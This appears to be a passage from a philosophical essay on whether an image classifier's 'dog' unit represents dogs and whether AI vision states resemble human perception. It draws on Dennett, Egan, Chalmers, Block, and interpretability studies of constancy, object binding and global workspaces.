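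In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains why such beliefs are more than a fiction, using pictures of five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Each picture has 900 dots, so sending it dot by dot, as a bit map, takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are out of place, the sender can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits, so the whole message needs little more than 90. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. With enough noise, listing the exceptions makes the description at least as long as the bit map, and no pattern remains.

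The engineer can apply this test to unit D's record on the 10,000 photographs. For each group of pictures, the cost of specifying every response is about the number of pictures times the uncertainty about one response, worked out in the same way as *H*(dog). The 1,000 dogs cost 469 bits and the other 9,000 pictures cost 1,095, or 1,564 in all. These are the costs of several descriptions, leaving out the few bits needed to state the rates:

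| What the description uses | Bits for all 10,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the bit map) | 10,000 |
| The number of pictures for which the unit fires | about 4,840 |
| Which pictures show dogs | about 1,560 |
| Which pictures show dogs or foxes | about 1,320 |

"Dog" and "dog or fox" both describe real patterns by this standard, and "dog or fox" is the slightly shorter description, so the engineer still needs the training record to show that the response to the fox was a mistake. The test does count against the bare list of 1,049 pictures, which takes about 4,840 bits to write out, over three times as many as "dog".

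### Describing the unit by its weights or by dogs

The engineer could also describe unit D by giving the weights of all the layers up to it. If there are 5 million weights of 32 bits each, this takes 160 million bits. This description needs no list of exceptions, but listing the exceptions to "dog" takes only about 0.16 bits per photograph, so the weights would become the shorter description only after about a billion photographs.

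Both descriptions apply to new images. The weights give the unit's exact value for any image, including noise metamers and photographs altered in ways that people don't notice. "Dog" often gives the wrong prediction for those images, so the engineer should go back to the weights. But the weights give no prediction until there are pixels to feed in. If a neighbour is bringing a poodle tomorrow, the engineer can already predict, with a probability of about 0.9, that unit D will fire for its photograph. To get this from the weights, the engineer would have to simulate the poodle, the light and the camera many times and count the results. If someone retrains the classifier from new random weights, the old weights don't help predict the new ones, but it is still reasonable to expect some unit or direction that responds to dogs.

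Dennett illustrates the same point with Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. According to Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, they would miss patterns that absorb physical disturbances "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". Similarly, nearly every pixel may change when the poodle turns its head, but the prediction about unit D stays the same.

However, the description is short only for someone who can already recognise dogs. A Martian who couldn't would need instructions for recognising them, perhaps as long as the classifier's own weights. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves, and proposes measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be enough to compute the interpretation. For unit D, the program only has to read one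 number and compare it with a threshold, so it can be very short. The contorted mappings that make a random network appear to follow an algorithm would need long programs. Program length would be a firmer basis for the engineer's claim, because it depends much less on who is describing the network.

Another objection is that predicting a system's behaviour leaves out how the system produces it. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintended cues from its handler. A classifier could similarly respond to a photographer's watermark if all the dog pictures had one. An observer who assumed that it recognised dogs would still predict its labels perfectly for those pictures. Dennett can answer that the predictions would fail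 on other pictures. That is true of watermarks, but Grzankowski thinks that intelligence and understanding depend on the inner process itself, and he recommends studying the activations and weights directly.

Dennett leaves room for such study. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains that he separates the claim that there is a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a similar pattern inside the head produces it, and that he thinks people can doubt the inner pattern without doubting the outer one. The swaps give the engineer evidence about the classifier's inner pattern, but Dennett's account doesn't require such evidence to call something a believer.

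### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan is a realist about the vehicles but not about the part of their content that mentions dogs. As *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) presents her view, the explanation relies on a state's mathematical content, which is the function that the mechanism computes. For unit D, this is ultimately some function of the pixels. "Dog" belongs to what she calls an "intentional gloss", which helps the engineer see why computing that function is useful for sorting photographs.

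The case for this view is clearest if we imagine someone installing the same classifier weights in a submarine, where the grid of numbers comes from sonar. Unit D still computes the same function of the grid, although no dogs are involved. The explanation of how the unit gets from its inputs to its value must be the same in both places, so the content "dog" can't be that explanation.

A realist can reply that content depends partly on a system's surroundings or history, so nobody should expect to find all of it in the mechanism. The mathematical description also doesn't explain why the unit computes a function that is high for nearly all dogs, out of the countless functions it could compute. It does so because the training photographs labelled "dog" had dogs in them, and if the engineer's description leaves dogs out, the match looks like a coincidence. Egan could answer that dogs explain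 where the function came from and why people want it, but not how the network computes it.

The choice affects what it means to say that unit D was wrong about the fox. Mathematically, nothing went wrong, because the unit did its usual computation. If content is a gloss, "wrong about the fox" expresses what the engineer wanted from the unit. Someone who thinks that training gave the unit a function will say that it failed by a standard that doesn't depend on the engineer. Both can run the same experiments, but a follower of Egan will not expect an experiment to show whether the unit means "dog" or "dog or fox" apart from what someone is trying to explain.

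### Networks without representations

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) argue against describing hidden layers as representing things in the world. The builder of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that manipulates symbols, decides what each symbol stands for. In a neural network, people assign meanings only to the inputs and outputs. Beckmann and colleagues argue that researchers who find symbols in between are relying on a philosophical picture of the mind and have little technical reason to do so. Engineers often reuse a late layer's activations for another task, but Beckmann and colleagues say this makes the activations representations "for the scientist", who chose the task.

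They prefer to describe trained networks in terms of habit, drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A blind man who is used to his cane feels the kerb at its tip. He doesn't work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and then the kerb's shape from that position. His past experience has changed how he perceives, and he doesn't consult a stored record of it. Similarly, a network keeps no copy of each training photograph, and all its weights act together on each new image. On this account, unit D's high value is part of a practised response, and there is no need to ask what it stands for.

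This is a good argument against treating unit D as a symbol, but realists need not claim that it is one. Thomson and Piccinini explicitly avoid committing to a language of thought, and their three criteria don't mention symbols. The remark about scientists also fits a probe better than it fits unit D, since the swaps showed that the network's own later layers use the unit's value. Beckmann and colleagues think researchers are nowhere near being able to break networks down into symbolic operations. But the hand-built curve detectors show that researchers can break at least a small part of a network down into steps they understand, whether or not those steps count as symbolic.

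*Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from pragmatism, which judges ideas by their usefulness. It holds that networks can work without truth or reference, and that if their states are about anything, this comes from patterns of use. On this view, the engineer's swaps would still matter, but it is harder to see what would make the response to the fox an error, other than people's practice of correcting such labels.

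One proposed test of realism is to compare different networks. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that if networks discover real patterns, networks of different designs should converge on them. An engineer who found dog units in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer could not rule out that the shared training labels had produced the agreement, so networks trained without labels would be a better test. Agreement between those networks would show that dogs form a real pattern in photographs, but Egan could accept that and still call the content of each unit a gloss.

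### Thermostats and hammers

If unit D represents dogs, critics may ask what stops a thermostat from representing the temperature, or a hammer from representing nails. The hammer is easy to exclude because, although it has a function and can fail at it, it has no internal state that carries information about nails and guides what it does. Supposing that the hammer wants to hit nails also doesn't help anyone predict its movements.

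The thermostat is harder to exclude. In a simple one, a metal strip bends with the temperature, similar bends correspond to similar temperatures, and the bending switches the boiler on or off. It arguably meets Thomson and Piccinini's criteria more clearly than unit D does, unless we insist on their wording, which refers to agents and organisms. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a very modest believer. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he points out how little its states mean, because the same device attached to a water tank or a train would regulate the water level or the speed instead. The more ways a system has of detecting things and acting on them, the harder it is to attach to something else without reorganising it. For Dennett, a long series of such gains leads from a thermostat to a person, with no point at which real representation begins.

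In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes that we ascribe beliefs and desires only where they unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and probably nothing in its chemistry is common to just those cases. Bennett's criterion excludes thermostats, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does.

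By either standard, unit D's inputs are much richer than a thermostat's. Its incoming weights are fitted to thousands of details of photographed dogs, so connecting them to sonar would make the unit useless, even though it would still compute the same function. No simple formula in terms of pixels picks out dogs in every pose. But the unit's effects are as limited as a thermostat's. It raises or lowers some category scores, and an engineer could rename "dog" as "stop" and connect the classifier to a brake without changing any weights. Someone who objects to saying that a thermostat believes things therefore has a better case against "the classifier believes there is a dog" than against "unit D represents dogs".

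### From the unit to the whole model

"The model sees a dog" doesn't follow from "this unit represents a dog", even when there is a dog. A car's fuel gauge can represent the tank as nearly empty, but the car doesn't take its tank to be in any condition. In a classifier, dog unit D may be high while a fox unit is higher, so the label is "fox". One part of the classifier then represents a dog, but the classifier as a whole does nothing appropriate to a dog's being there. The converse inference also fails, since a model might respond to dogs in all the right ways without having any single unit or direction that represents them.

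Dennett holds that an internal feature is a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that the intentional stance fits. If so, the engineer can't establish what unit D represents without first asking whether that stance fits the classifier. We can predict the label "dog" by supposing that the classifier believes there is a dog and wants to label it correctly, but we can predict it just as well from the design stance, by assuming that the classifier does what its engineers trained it to do. Dennett's view therefore gives little support to the claim that unit D represents something when the network only classifies images. It would give more if the same network guided a robot that looked for a missing dog, called it, and left food by the gate.

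Other accounts start from a system's individual internal states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses one in the style of Jerry Fodor, on which a system believes something if it has a state with that content and the right causal powers. The paper treats people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to language models as some evidence, open to defeat, that such undemanding ascriptions are correct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which starts closer to Dennett's view, suggests that an explicit internal representation is perhaps sufficient for belief but not necessary. Unit D is a reason for caution about sufficiency, because when the fox unit outweighs it, its state has the content but not the right causal powers.

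To support a claim about the whole model, the engineer would have to look at many kinds of behaviour together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does this for text. In the most capable models it examined, a single latent state was enough to reconstruct behaviour across 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of answer or decision. The reconstructions scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The engineer could adapt the method to a vision-language model by asking whether the animal might bark, whether to buy it a lead, and whether a visitor with a dog allergy should stay away. It would be reasonable to say that the model takes there to be a dog if one quantity for each photograph predicted all the answers, but not if the answers varied with the wording. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly counts inconsistent answers against ascribing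 beliefs, and treats the usefulness of ascribing agency as good evidence that a system really is an agent.

### Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes making such ascriptions systematically. He argues that interpretability researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, as well as for concepts. Finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system doesn't tell us whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, finding active states for a dog, a cat and chasing doesn't tell us which animal is chasing the other. Even when we know that a state represents a dog on the lawn, we still need to know the attitude. It could be a judgement that the dog is there, a supposition or, in a system that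 generates pictures, a goal.

His long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a system that lists another system's important attitudes as they change. For the fox photograph, part of a log for a vision-language model might look like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Perception-like state | There is a dog on the lawn |
| Judgement, with probability 0.7 | The animal is a fox |
| Goal | Answer the user's question about the animal |

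Someone who found only that a dog direction was active could not tell the first two lines of the table apart. Current methods are far from producing the whole table. Probes can detect propositions, but researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each one, using cases where they already know whether it is true. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that goes somewhat further. Their probes first identify names and countries, then detect which of them the model has bound together, and so recover facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they are better at finding concepts than propositions. None of these methods yet reliably distinguishes a goal from a judgement.

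The log would also have to record perceptual content that words don't capture, such as an exact shade of red. Chalmers suggests that this content might be specified mathematically instead. He notes that theories grounding content in information seem to work fairly well for perception, whereas for abstract concepts such as democracy it helps to look at how the system uses the state.

He answers the objection that only minds have attitudes by introducing *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The work can then proceed without a theory of mind, but the entry "perception-like state" can't show that the model perceives anything in the sense that people do. He concedes that a complete algorithmic description would often predict better than one that uses attitudes, but he thinks it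 wouldn't make attitudes unnecessary, because it would be hard to understand, miss generalisations, and leave out the system's reasons for acting. Williams and colleagues are pluralists too, and doubt that a network has one correct breakdown into parts. They suggest judging a breakdown by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

For the original classifier, an engineer could log "dog" as the content of unit D, but would have hardly any basis for recording whether that content was a judgement, a supposition or a goal. These attitudes differ in what a system goes on to do, and the classifier only ever outputs a label.

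## Judging whether the state is like a perceptual experience

A belief that the neighbour has bought a dog represents a dog, but it isn't much like seeing one. Unit D's state might represent a dog only in the way that a belief or a label does. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several features that distinguish perception from thought, but they developed these for people and other animals, and they disagree about which are essential. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block, 2023) gives one of the fullest accounts, though Block is less certain about what it implies for robots than for creatures that perceive.

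### Dependence on the present stimulus

People can think about dogs at any time, but they normally see one only while light from it reaches their eyes. Some philosophers, including Jacob Beck, use this dependence on current stimulation to separate perception from thought. Hallucination looks like a counterexample, since no dog is there to reflect light. A defender can reply that perceptual states have the function of depending on current stimulation, even though hallucinations fail to perform it.

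Unit D passes this test because the pixels and the weights completely determine its value. But the same is true of the label "dog", which nobody would call a perceptual state. The test is informative about animals because they may also be able to think about absent things, whereas a classifier has no other kind of state to compare with.

A vision-language model provides a better comparison, because text alone can put its language model into states that involve dogs, and such models often describe images they were never given. Suppose the engineer finds a direction in the language model that is active for photographs of dogs, and measures it with two pictures and two questions. These average activations are invented:

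| | Question doesn't mention a dog | Question mentions a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Photograph of an empty lawn | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Changing the picture shifts the activation by about 7.5, while changing the question shifts it by about 0.4, so the state depends mainly on the picture, as a perceptual state should. If the question had raised the activation to 7 for the empty lawn, the state would be more like a thought about dogs that a picture can also trigger.

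### Constancy

A plate seen at an angle still looks round, although its image on the retina is an ellipse, and a white wall still looks white in the shade. Tyler Burge takes such constancies to mark where perception begins. A simple organism can move towards light by reacting to how strongly the light stimulates its surface, without representing anything beyond that surface. A system with constancy separates the effects of the object from those of distance, angle or lighting, so there is more reason to think its states are about the object.

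To show constancy, a unit must respond the same way to one surface in different lights, and differently to two different surfaces that send the same light to the camera. A stable response isn't enough, because a unit that ignored brightness would respond equally to a white wall in the sun and in the shade, but also to a white wall and a grey one.

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models in 236 experiments on constancy of shape, colour and size. The experiments used photographs and videos, some adapted from classic psychology experiments. Average accuracy was 72.3 per cent for shape, 58.8 for colour and 58.4 for size. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 91.1 per cent overall. Accuracy rose on average by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but parameter count explained only 28 per cent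 of the variation between models. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the averages probably understate what current models can do.

The higher score for shape is based on few questions. The results for individual models are consistent with there being about 30 questions on shape, 50 on colour and 156 on size. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may solve the shape problems with simple geometric shortcuts. They report no human scores, so it is hard to tell whether 58 per cent is a poor result on these questions.

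A more serious limitation is that Sun and colleagues recorded only the models' answers. A model asked about the shape of a plate seen from the side can answer "round" because plates usually are. They ask whether the models have a functional constancy, which would be a real insensitivity to changes in viewing conditions, or only a correlational one that comes from having seen many similar pictures. An engineer would have to examine the models' internal states to find out.

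For size, the engineer could photograph a dog that is 60 centimetres tall, then photograph it again from twice as far away. In the second photograph its image is half as high, the same as that of a 30-centimetre dog at the original distance. The engineer trains a probe to read dogs' heights from a layer, using photographs from the original distance, and then applies it to the distant dog. Psychologists measure constancy in people with an index of this kind, named after Egon Brunswik:

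constancy = (estimated height − 30) / (60 − 30)

An estimate of 54 centimetres gives 0.8. A score of 1 means complete constancy, and 0 means that the estimate follows the size of the image. A low score would be hard to interpret, because real height and image height rise together at a single distance, so the probe may have learned image height instead. A high score could come from the model recognising the breed, so the engineer should repeat the test with plain blocks, which have no usual size. Unit D's high values for both near and distant dogs would not show size constancy, because they might carry no information about size.

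### Picture-like format and illusory contours

According to Block, perception is by its nature iconic, non-conceptual and non-propositional, and thought is not. "Iconic" means roughly picture-like. Parts of a photograph stand for parts of the scene, and a photograph can't show a dog without showing it in some position. The sentence "There is a dog" leaves the position open and has no part that stands for the dog's left ear. Other philosophers disagree with Block. John McDowell holds that perception is conceptual, and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that it is not iconic. Jerry Fodor instead distinguished perception from thought by its being fast, automatic and largely unaffected by what the person knows.

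Block distinguishes a representation's format (the structure of its vehicle) from its content, and thinks that perceptions and thoughts can have the same or similar contents. If they can, showing that unit D represents a dog is not enough to show that it represents the dog perceptually.

The early layers of a convolutional network are fairly picture-like, since neighbouring positions in a layer's maps stand for neighbouring places in the photograph. Unit D is a single number that doesn't specify the dog's position or posture, so on its own it is more like a word. The rest of its layer may supply those details. Probes for position and posture would show whether the information is there, but a list of words such as "dog, brown, sitting" could also pass that test. A more informative test would be to turn a model dog a few degrees at a time and measure whether the layer's state changes gradually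 with the angle.

Block also argues against inferring perceptual content from recognition. He writes that he can recognise a pipe wrench by sight without seeing it *as* a pipe wrench. He thinks people do perceive some things of this abstract kind, such as faces and causation, but he wants independent evidence in each case. One of his markers of perception is adaptation, as when someone who has stared at a waterfall then sees the rocks beside it drift upwards. An ordinary classifier can't show adaptation, because nothing carries over from one photograph to the next.

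Another of Block's markers is the filling in of illusory contours. In a Kanizsa square, four discs, each with a sector cut out, are arranged so that people see the edges of a square in the blank space between them. *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, does something similar. Tilting the cut-out sectors makes the sides of the square bulge outwards ("fat") or inwards ("thin"). People find it easier to tell fat from thin by the illusory edges than by the tilt of each sector.

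The researchers kept what AlexNet had learned from photographs and trained a new last step to sort fat from thin, using 22,000 pictures in which real curves joined the discs. The network was wrong on 2.7 per cent of new pictures. They then added random noise to each picture and made the shapes faint enough that the network was right about 75 per cent of the time. They ran 100,000 trials with the real curves and 100,000 without them. If noise in some part of the picture tends to push the answer towards "fat", the network must be using that part. The standard calculation averages the noise in four groups of trials:

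map = (*n*_FF + *n*_TF) − (*n*_TT + *n*_FT)

The first letter gives the shape shown, fat or thin, and the second gives the answer. Because AlexNet answered "fat" too often, the researchers mainly used a related measure, the correlation between the noise at each pixel and the input to the final decision.

Both the discs and the real curves affected AlexNet's answers, but when the curves were removed, only the discs did. In an earlier experiment on people, the blank region between the discs also affected the answers. AlexNet's training strongly favored using that region, because the real curves had always been there, so the result is good evidence that this network did not fill in the missing curves.

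The experiment by Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues is much weaker evidence about networks in general. It tested AlexNet, which dates from 2012, and they suggest that a network with feedback connections, or one trained on more partly hidden objects, might behave differently. Their method also assumes that the effects of the pixels simply add up. People saw each picture for only half a second, and with more time they might have relied on the discs too, though the researchers think this unlikely. The engineer could run the same experiment on the classifier, but a failure would show that unit D's state isn't perceptual only if every perceiver must fill in contours as people do.

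### Objects that persist

*Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) reviews how psychologists explain people's ability to see separate objects that last through time. The visual system first groups features that seem to belong together. It also completes hidden parts, so a dog behind a fence looks like one dog rather than a row of separate strips. For a few of the groups, it then opens an "object file", a record that stays with an object as it moves and changes. Someone can therefore take an object in the sky for a bird, then for a plane, and still be tracking the same object. People can track a few moving targets this way even when the targets pass behind something.

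Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that feedforward networks, where information passes through the layers once in one direction, lack such representations. These networks process each frame of a video separately, so their states depend only on the current input. If a dog walks behind a van, unit D's activation drops as soon as the dog is out of view, while a person still takes the dog to be there. Dependence on the stimulus and persistence therefore conflict as marks of perception. A philosopher who wants to keep both marks could classify the record of the hidden dog as memory.

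Networks may still group the parts of a visible object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. The best probe multiplies the vectors *x* and *y* for the two patches together, after learned transformations *W*₁ and *W*₂:

*p*(same object) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

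The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Attention also works by multiplying pairs of vectors, so the network's own later layers could plausibly extract this information. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, and a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The last column gives the share of that baseline's errors that each probe removed:

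| Image encoder | How it learned | Accuracy (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | From pictures alone, by matching different views of a picture | 90.2 | 64 |
| Supervised transformer | From ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP | By matching pictures to captions | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE | By restoring hidden patches | 76.3 | 14 |

DINOv2's states distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object. In a test picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers separated the cars, while later layers grouped them. An engineer who looked for two separate dogs only in unit D's late layer might therefore miss a distinction the network made earlier.

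To find out whether the network uses this information, Li, Salehi and colleagues took the part of the state that their probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of each picture. A newly trained readout then outlined individual objects less accurately, scoring 28.2 per cent instead of 35.1. Supplying the correct grouping raised the score to 37.0. Shuffling also increased the loss that DINOv2 was trained to reduce. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and task performance. Any large disturbance may do some damage, so a control that shuffled an equally large but irrelevant part of the state would help.

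Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, points out that two patches chosen at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without connecting an object's distant parts. Singal measured how the probability of "same object" changes with the distance *d* between two patches that do belong together:

*p*(same | *d*) = *a* exp(−*d*/λ) + *c*

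For DINOv3 on one collection of photographs, the probability the probe assigned to two patches coming from the same object fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart, where different objects became slightly more likely. In another collection, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects and 61.6 per cent for the largest. Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches look alike.

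Singal's more revealing finding is that the probes were 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to recognise that two patches came from different objects when the objects were of the same kind. Simply comparing the patches' features gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. With two dogs side by side, an encoder may represent many dog features without clearly representing which head belongs to which body. It may also only weakly represent the parts of a large dog that fills the photograph as belonging to one object.

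These experiments used still pictures, so they did not test persistence. To test it, the engineer would need a model that processes several video frames together. While the dog is behind the van, the engineer could use probes trained on visible dogs to look for the dog's position and direction of movement in the model's internal state. The engineer could then change the position recorded in that state and see whether the model predicts that the dog will reappear somewhere else. The original classifier cannot pass this test because it processes one photograph at a time.

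### Availability for many kinds of behaviour

Someone who sees a dog can name it, step around it, draw it, or decide not to let the cat out. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed, most processing in the brain happens in specialised systems outside awareness, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace where many systems can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that to be conscious of something just is for information about it to enter the workspace. This availability to many systems is a mark of *conscious* perception specifically, since they accept that the brain can process faces, for example, without awareness.

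Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find the states that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the state *h* at one position in the text would affect the final layer's state there and at later positions, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

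*J*_layer = average of ∂*h*_final, *t*′ / ∂*h*_layer, *t*, for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Combining *J* with the model's final step, which turns states into scores for words, gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. A state that lies along the direction for "dog" makes the model more disposed to produce that word at some point. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer.

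In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of the chosen item with that of another item. They divided each item's representation into a J-space part, typically only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder, and rescaled the two to equal strength. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder.

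The researchers selected the J-space for its effects on words, so its advantage in a naming task is partly a result of that selection. Evidence from other tasks is more important. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then gave French as the passage's language, "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model used one representation for several kinds of reasoning and relied on something else for routine next-word prediction.

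Nearly all of this evidence concerns text. Gurnee and colleagues give one example of their method detecting a model's recognition of a face in an image, but a single reading does not show what the model can do with that recognition. For a photograph of a dog, the engineer could replace "dog" with "cat" in the J-space and ask the model what sound the animal makes, what it eats and whether it needs a lead. If all the answers changed to fit a cat, the content would be widely available.

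Even if the state is available, it might be a thought rather than a perceptual experience. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the strongest word in the J-space across a range of layers, although no orange had appeared in the input. An available state therefore supports a comparison with seeing only if it also depends on the stimulus.

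The brain's workspace also has a feature that the J-space may lack, called ignition. When a stimulus gets strong enough, brain activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a multimodal model an image at gradually increasing contrast, to test whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually. In later analyses that they report, ambiguous evidence remained ambiguous in the first layers, but the J-space soon settled on one possibility. An abrupt switch would not by itself show ignition, since a single unit with a steep response can produce one. The engineer should also check whether many later processes gain access to the content at the same point.

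Another difference is that brain activity circulates and can continue without input, while each pass through a transformer goes in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache allow that the sequence of layers and the model's use of its own earlier words may partly make up for this. Unit D in the original classifier, which affects only category scores, is much less like a workspace than anything in Claude.

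### Similarity to human vision

A network could have every mark of perception and still see very differently from people, as an octopus presumably does. Similarity to human vision is therefore a separate standard. Researchers often measure it by representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems without matching up their parts:

1. They show both systems the same images and record each system's pattern of activity for every image. For people, these are usually brain recordings.
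2. For every pair of images *i* and *j*, they calculate the dissimilarity within one system, commonly as *d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *r*(*i*, *j*), where *r* is the correlation between the two patterns.
3. They do the same for the other system, which gives two lists of *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dissimilarities for *n* images.
4. They rank each list and correlate the ranks. With δ as the difference between a pair's two ranks, and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)).
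5. They compare the result with how well one person's list predicts other people's, since a network can't be expected to do much better than that.

An invented example with four photographs gives six pairs:

| Pair | Network | Human brain | Network's rank | Brain's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fox | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Car and boat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Fox and car | 0.70 | 0.85 | 3 | 4 |
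| Dog and car | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 |
| Fox and boat | 0.85 | 0.95 | 5 | 6 |
| Dog and boat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 6 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. This seemingly respectable score comes from both systems separating animals from vehicles. Across the four pairs that combine an animal with a vehicle, the correlation is −0.2. Four pairs are far too few to show a real disagreement, but even with hundreds of images, a few obvious groups can raise the overall correlation in the same way.

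A high score also doesn't explain why the two systems group the images as they do. If all the animals stood on grass and all the vehicles on tarmac, a network that responded only to the ground could match the brain well. The score doesn't establish what the states represent, either. Suppose any two animals are 0.2 apart, any two vehicles are 0.2 apart, and every animal is 0.8 from every vehicle. If a network swapped its patterns for animals with its patterns for vehicles, the dissimilarities would stay the same. Finally, the comparison doesn't show that either system uses the measured differences.

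Researchers can also look for specific effects known from experiments on people and animals. One group found several of these in a network trained only to recognise objects. The network showed the Thatcher effect, in which upside-down eyes and mouths are obvious in an upright face but hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. It also confused mirror images and followed Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable difference between two stimuli is proportional to their size or strength. But it lacked other effects, including the human ways of processing three-dimensional shape, surface patterns, hidden parts of objects and natural parts. It also lacked the human tendency to respond to overall shape before detail.

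These findings weaken the case for treating any single effect as a sign of perceptual experience. Block cites Weber's law as something that many kinds of perceptual systems share. If a network can come to follow the law just by learning to recognise objects, then following it is at best weak evidence that the network has experiences.

Researchers disagree about what such differences mean for networks as models of human vision. Many expect more training data or small design changes to remove them. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reply that a network can predict brain responses to photographs while working differently from the brain, and that controlled experiments should count for more than such predictions. Peters and Kriegeskorte partly agree with both sides. They think current networks don't represent objects as humans do, and they propose using psychologists' tasks to develop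 better networks.

The controlled experiments are more useful than an overall score for deciding how to describe unit D. If the layer doesn't represent hidden parts, that bears directly on whether its state for a dog behind a fence is "as of" a whole dog. An overall score, such as a correlation of 0.6 with the brain, could be compatible with either answer.

### Phenomenal character

Phenomenal character is what an experience is like for whoever has it, such as the way brown fur looks. Even if a model had all the marks above and closely resembled human vision, researchers would still disagree about whether its states had phenomenal character, because they disagree about whether having the right functions is enough. Dehaene and Naccache think it is, but they advise caution about Claude because it differs from people, for example in lacking a body and lasting memories of events. Gurnee and colleagues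 take no position on experience and claim only to study access. Block argues that a state can be phenomenally conscious without being accessible in the way the workspace theory requires.

Some researchers who explain experience by function think the workspace is the wrong function. In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) object that a workspace helps with thinking, remembering and talking in general, so its reduced activity in a coma may reflect the loss of those abilities rather than the loss of experience in particular. They also mention people with aphantasia, who report no vivid mental images but can still rotate shapes in their minds. They propose that a system is functionally sentient if its sensory signals are both "assertoric" and "qualitative".

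An assertoric signal presents itself as showing how the world is, and the system can't easily ignore it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Demin and colleagues express this as a weighted sum, α*S* + Σβ_i*C*_i, in which the weight α on the sensory signal *S* is much larger than the weights β on conflicting information *C*. A signal is qualitative if it is immediately available to the system, reflects the system's own state, and has a place in a structure of similarities, as red is closer to pink than to blue. A language model that has only read about colours may correctly state that red is closer to pink, but it would be reporting how colours look to people.

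Unit D's layer may well be structured by similarity, with dogs closer to foxes than to cars, but the classifier has no separate knowledge that could conflict with the layer's state, and nothing in it reflects on that state. In a typical vision-language model, the encoder's state stays the same when the user writes that the animal is a fox, but only because the encoder never receives the text. The engineer would have to find out whether the state still influences the language model after the language model has accepted the correction. Even a clear success would not convince someone who doubts functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, because Demin and colleagues assume functionalism from the start.

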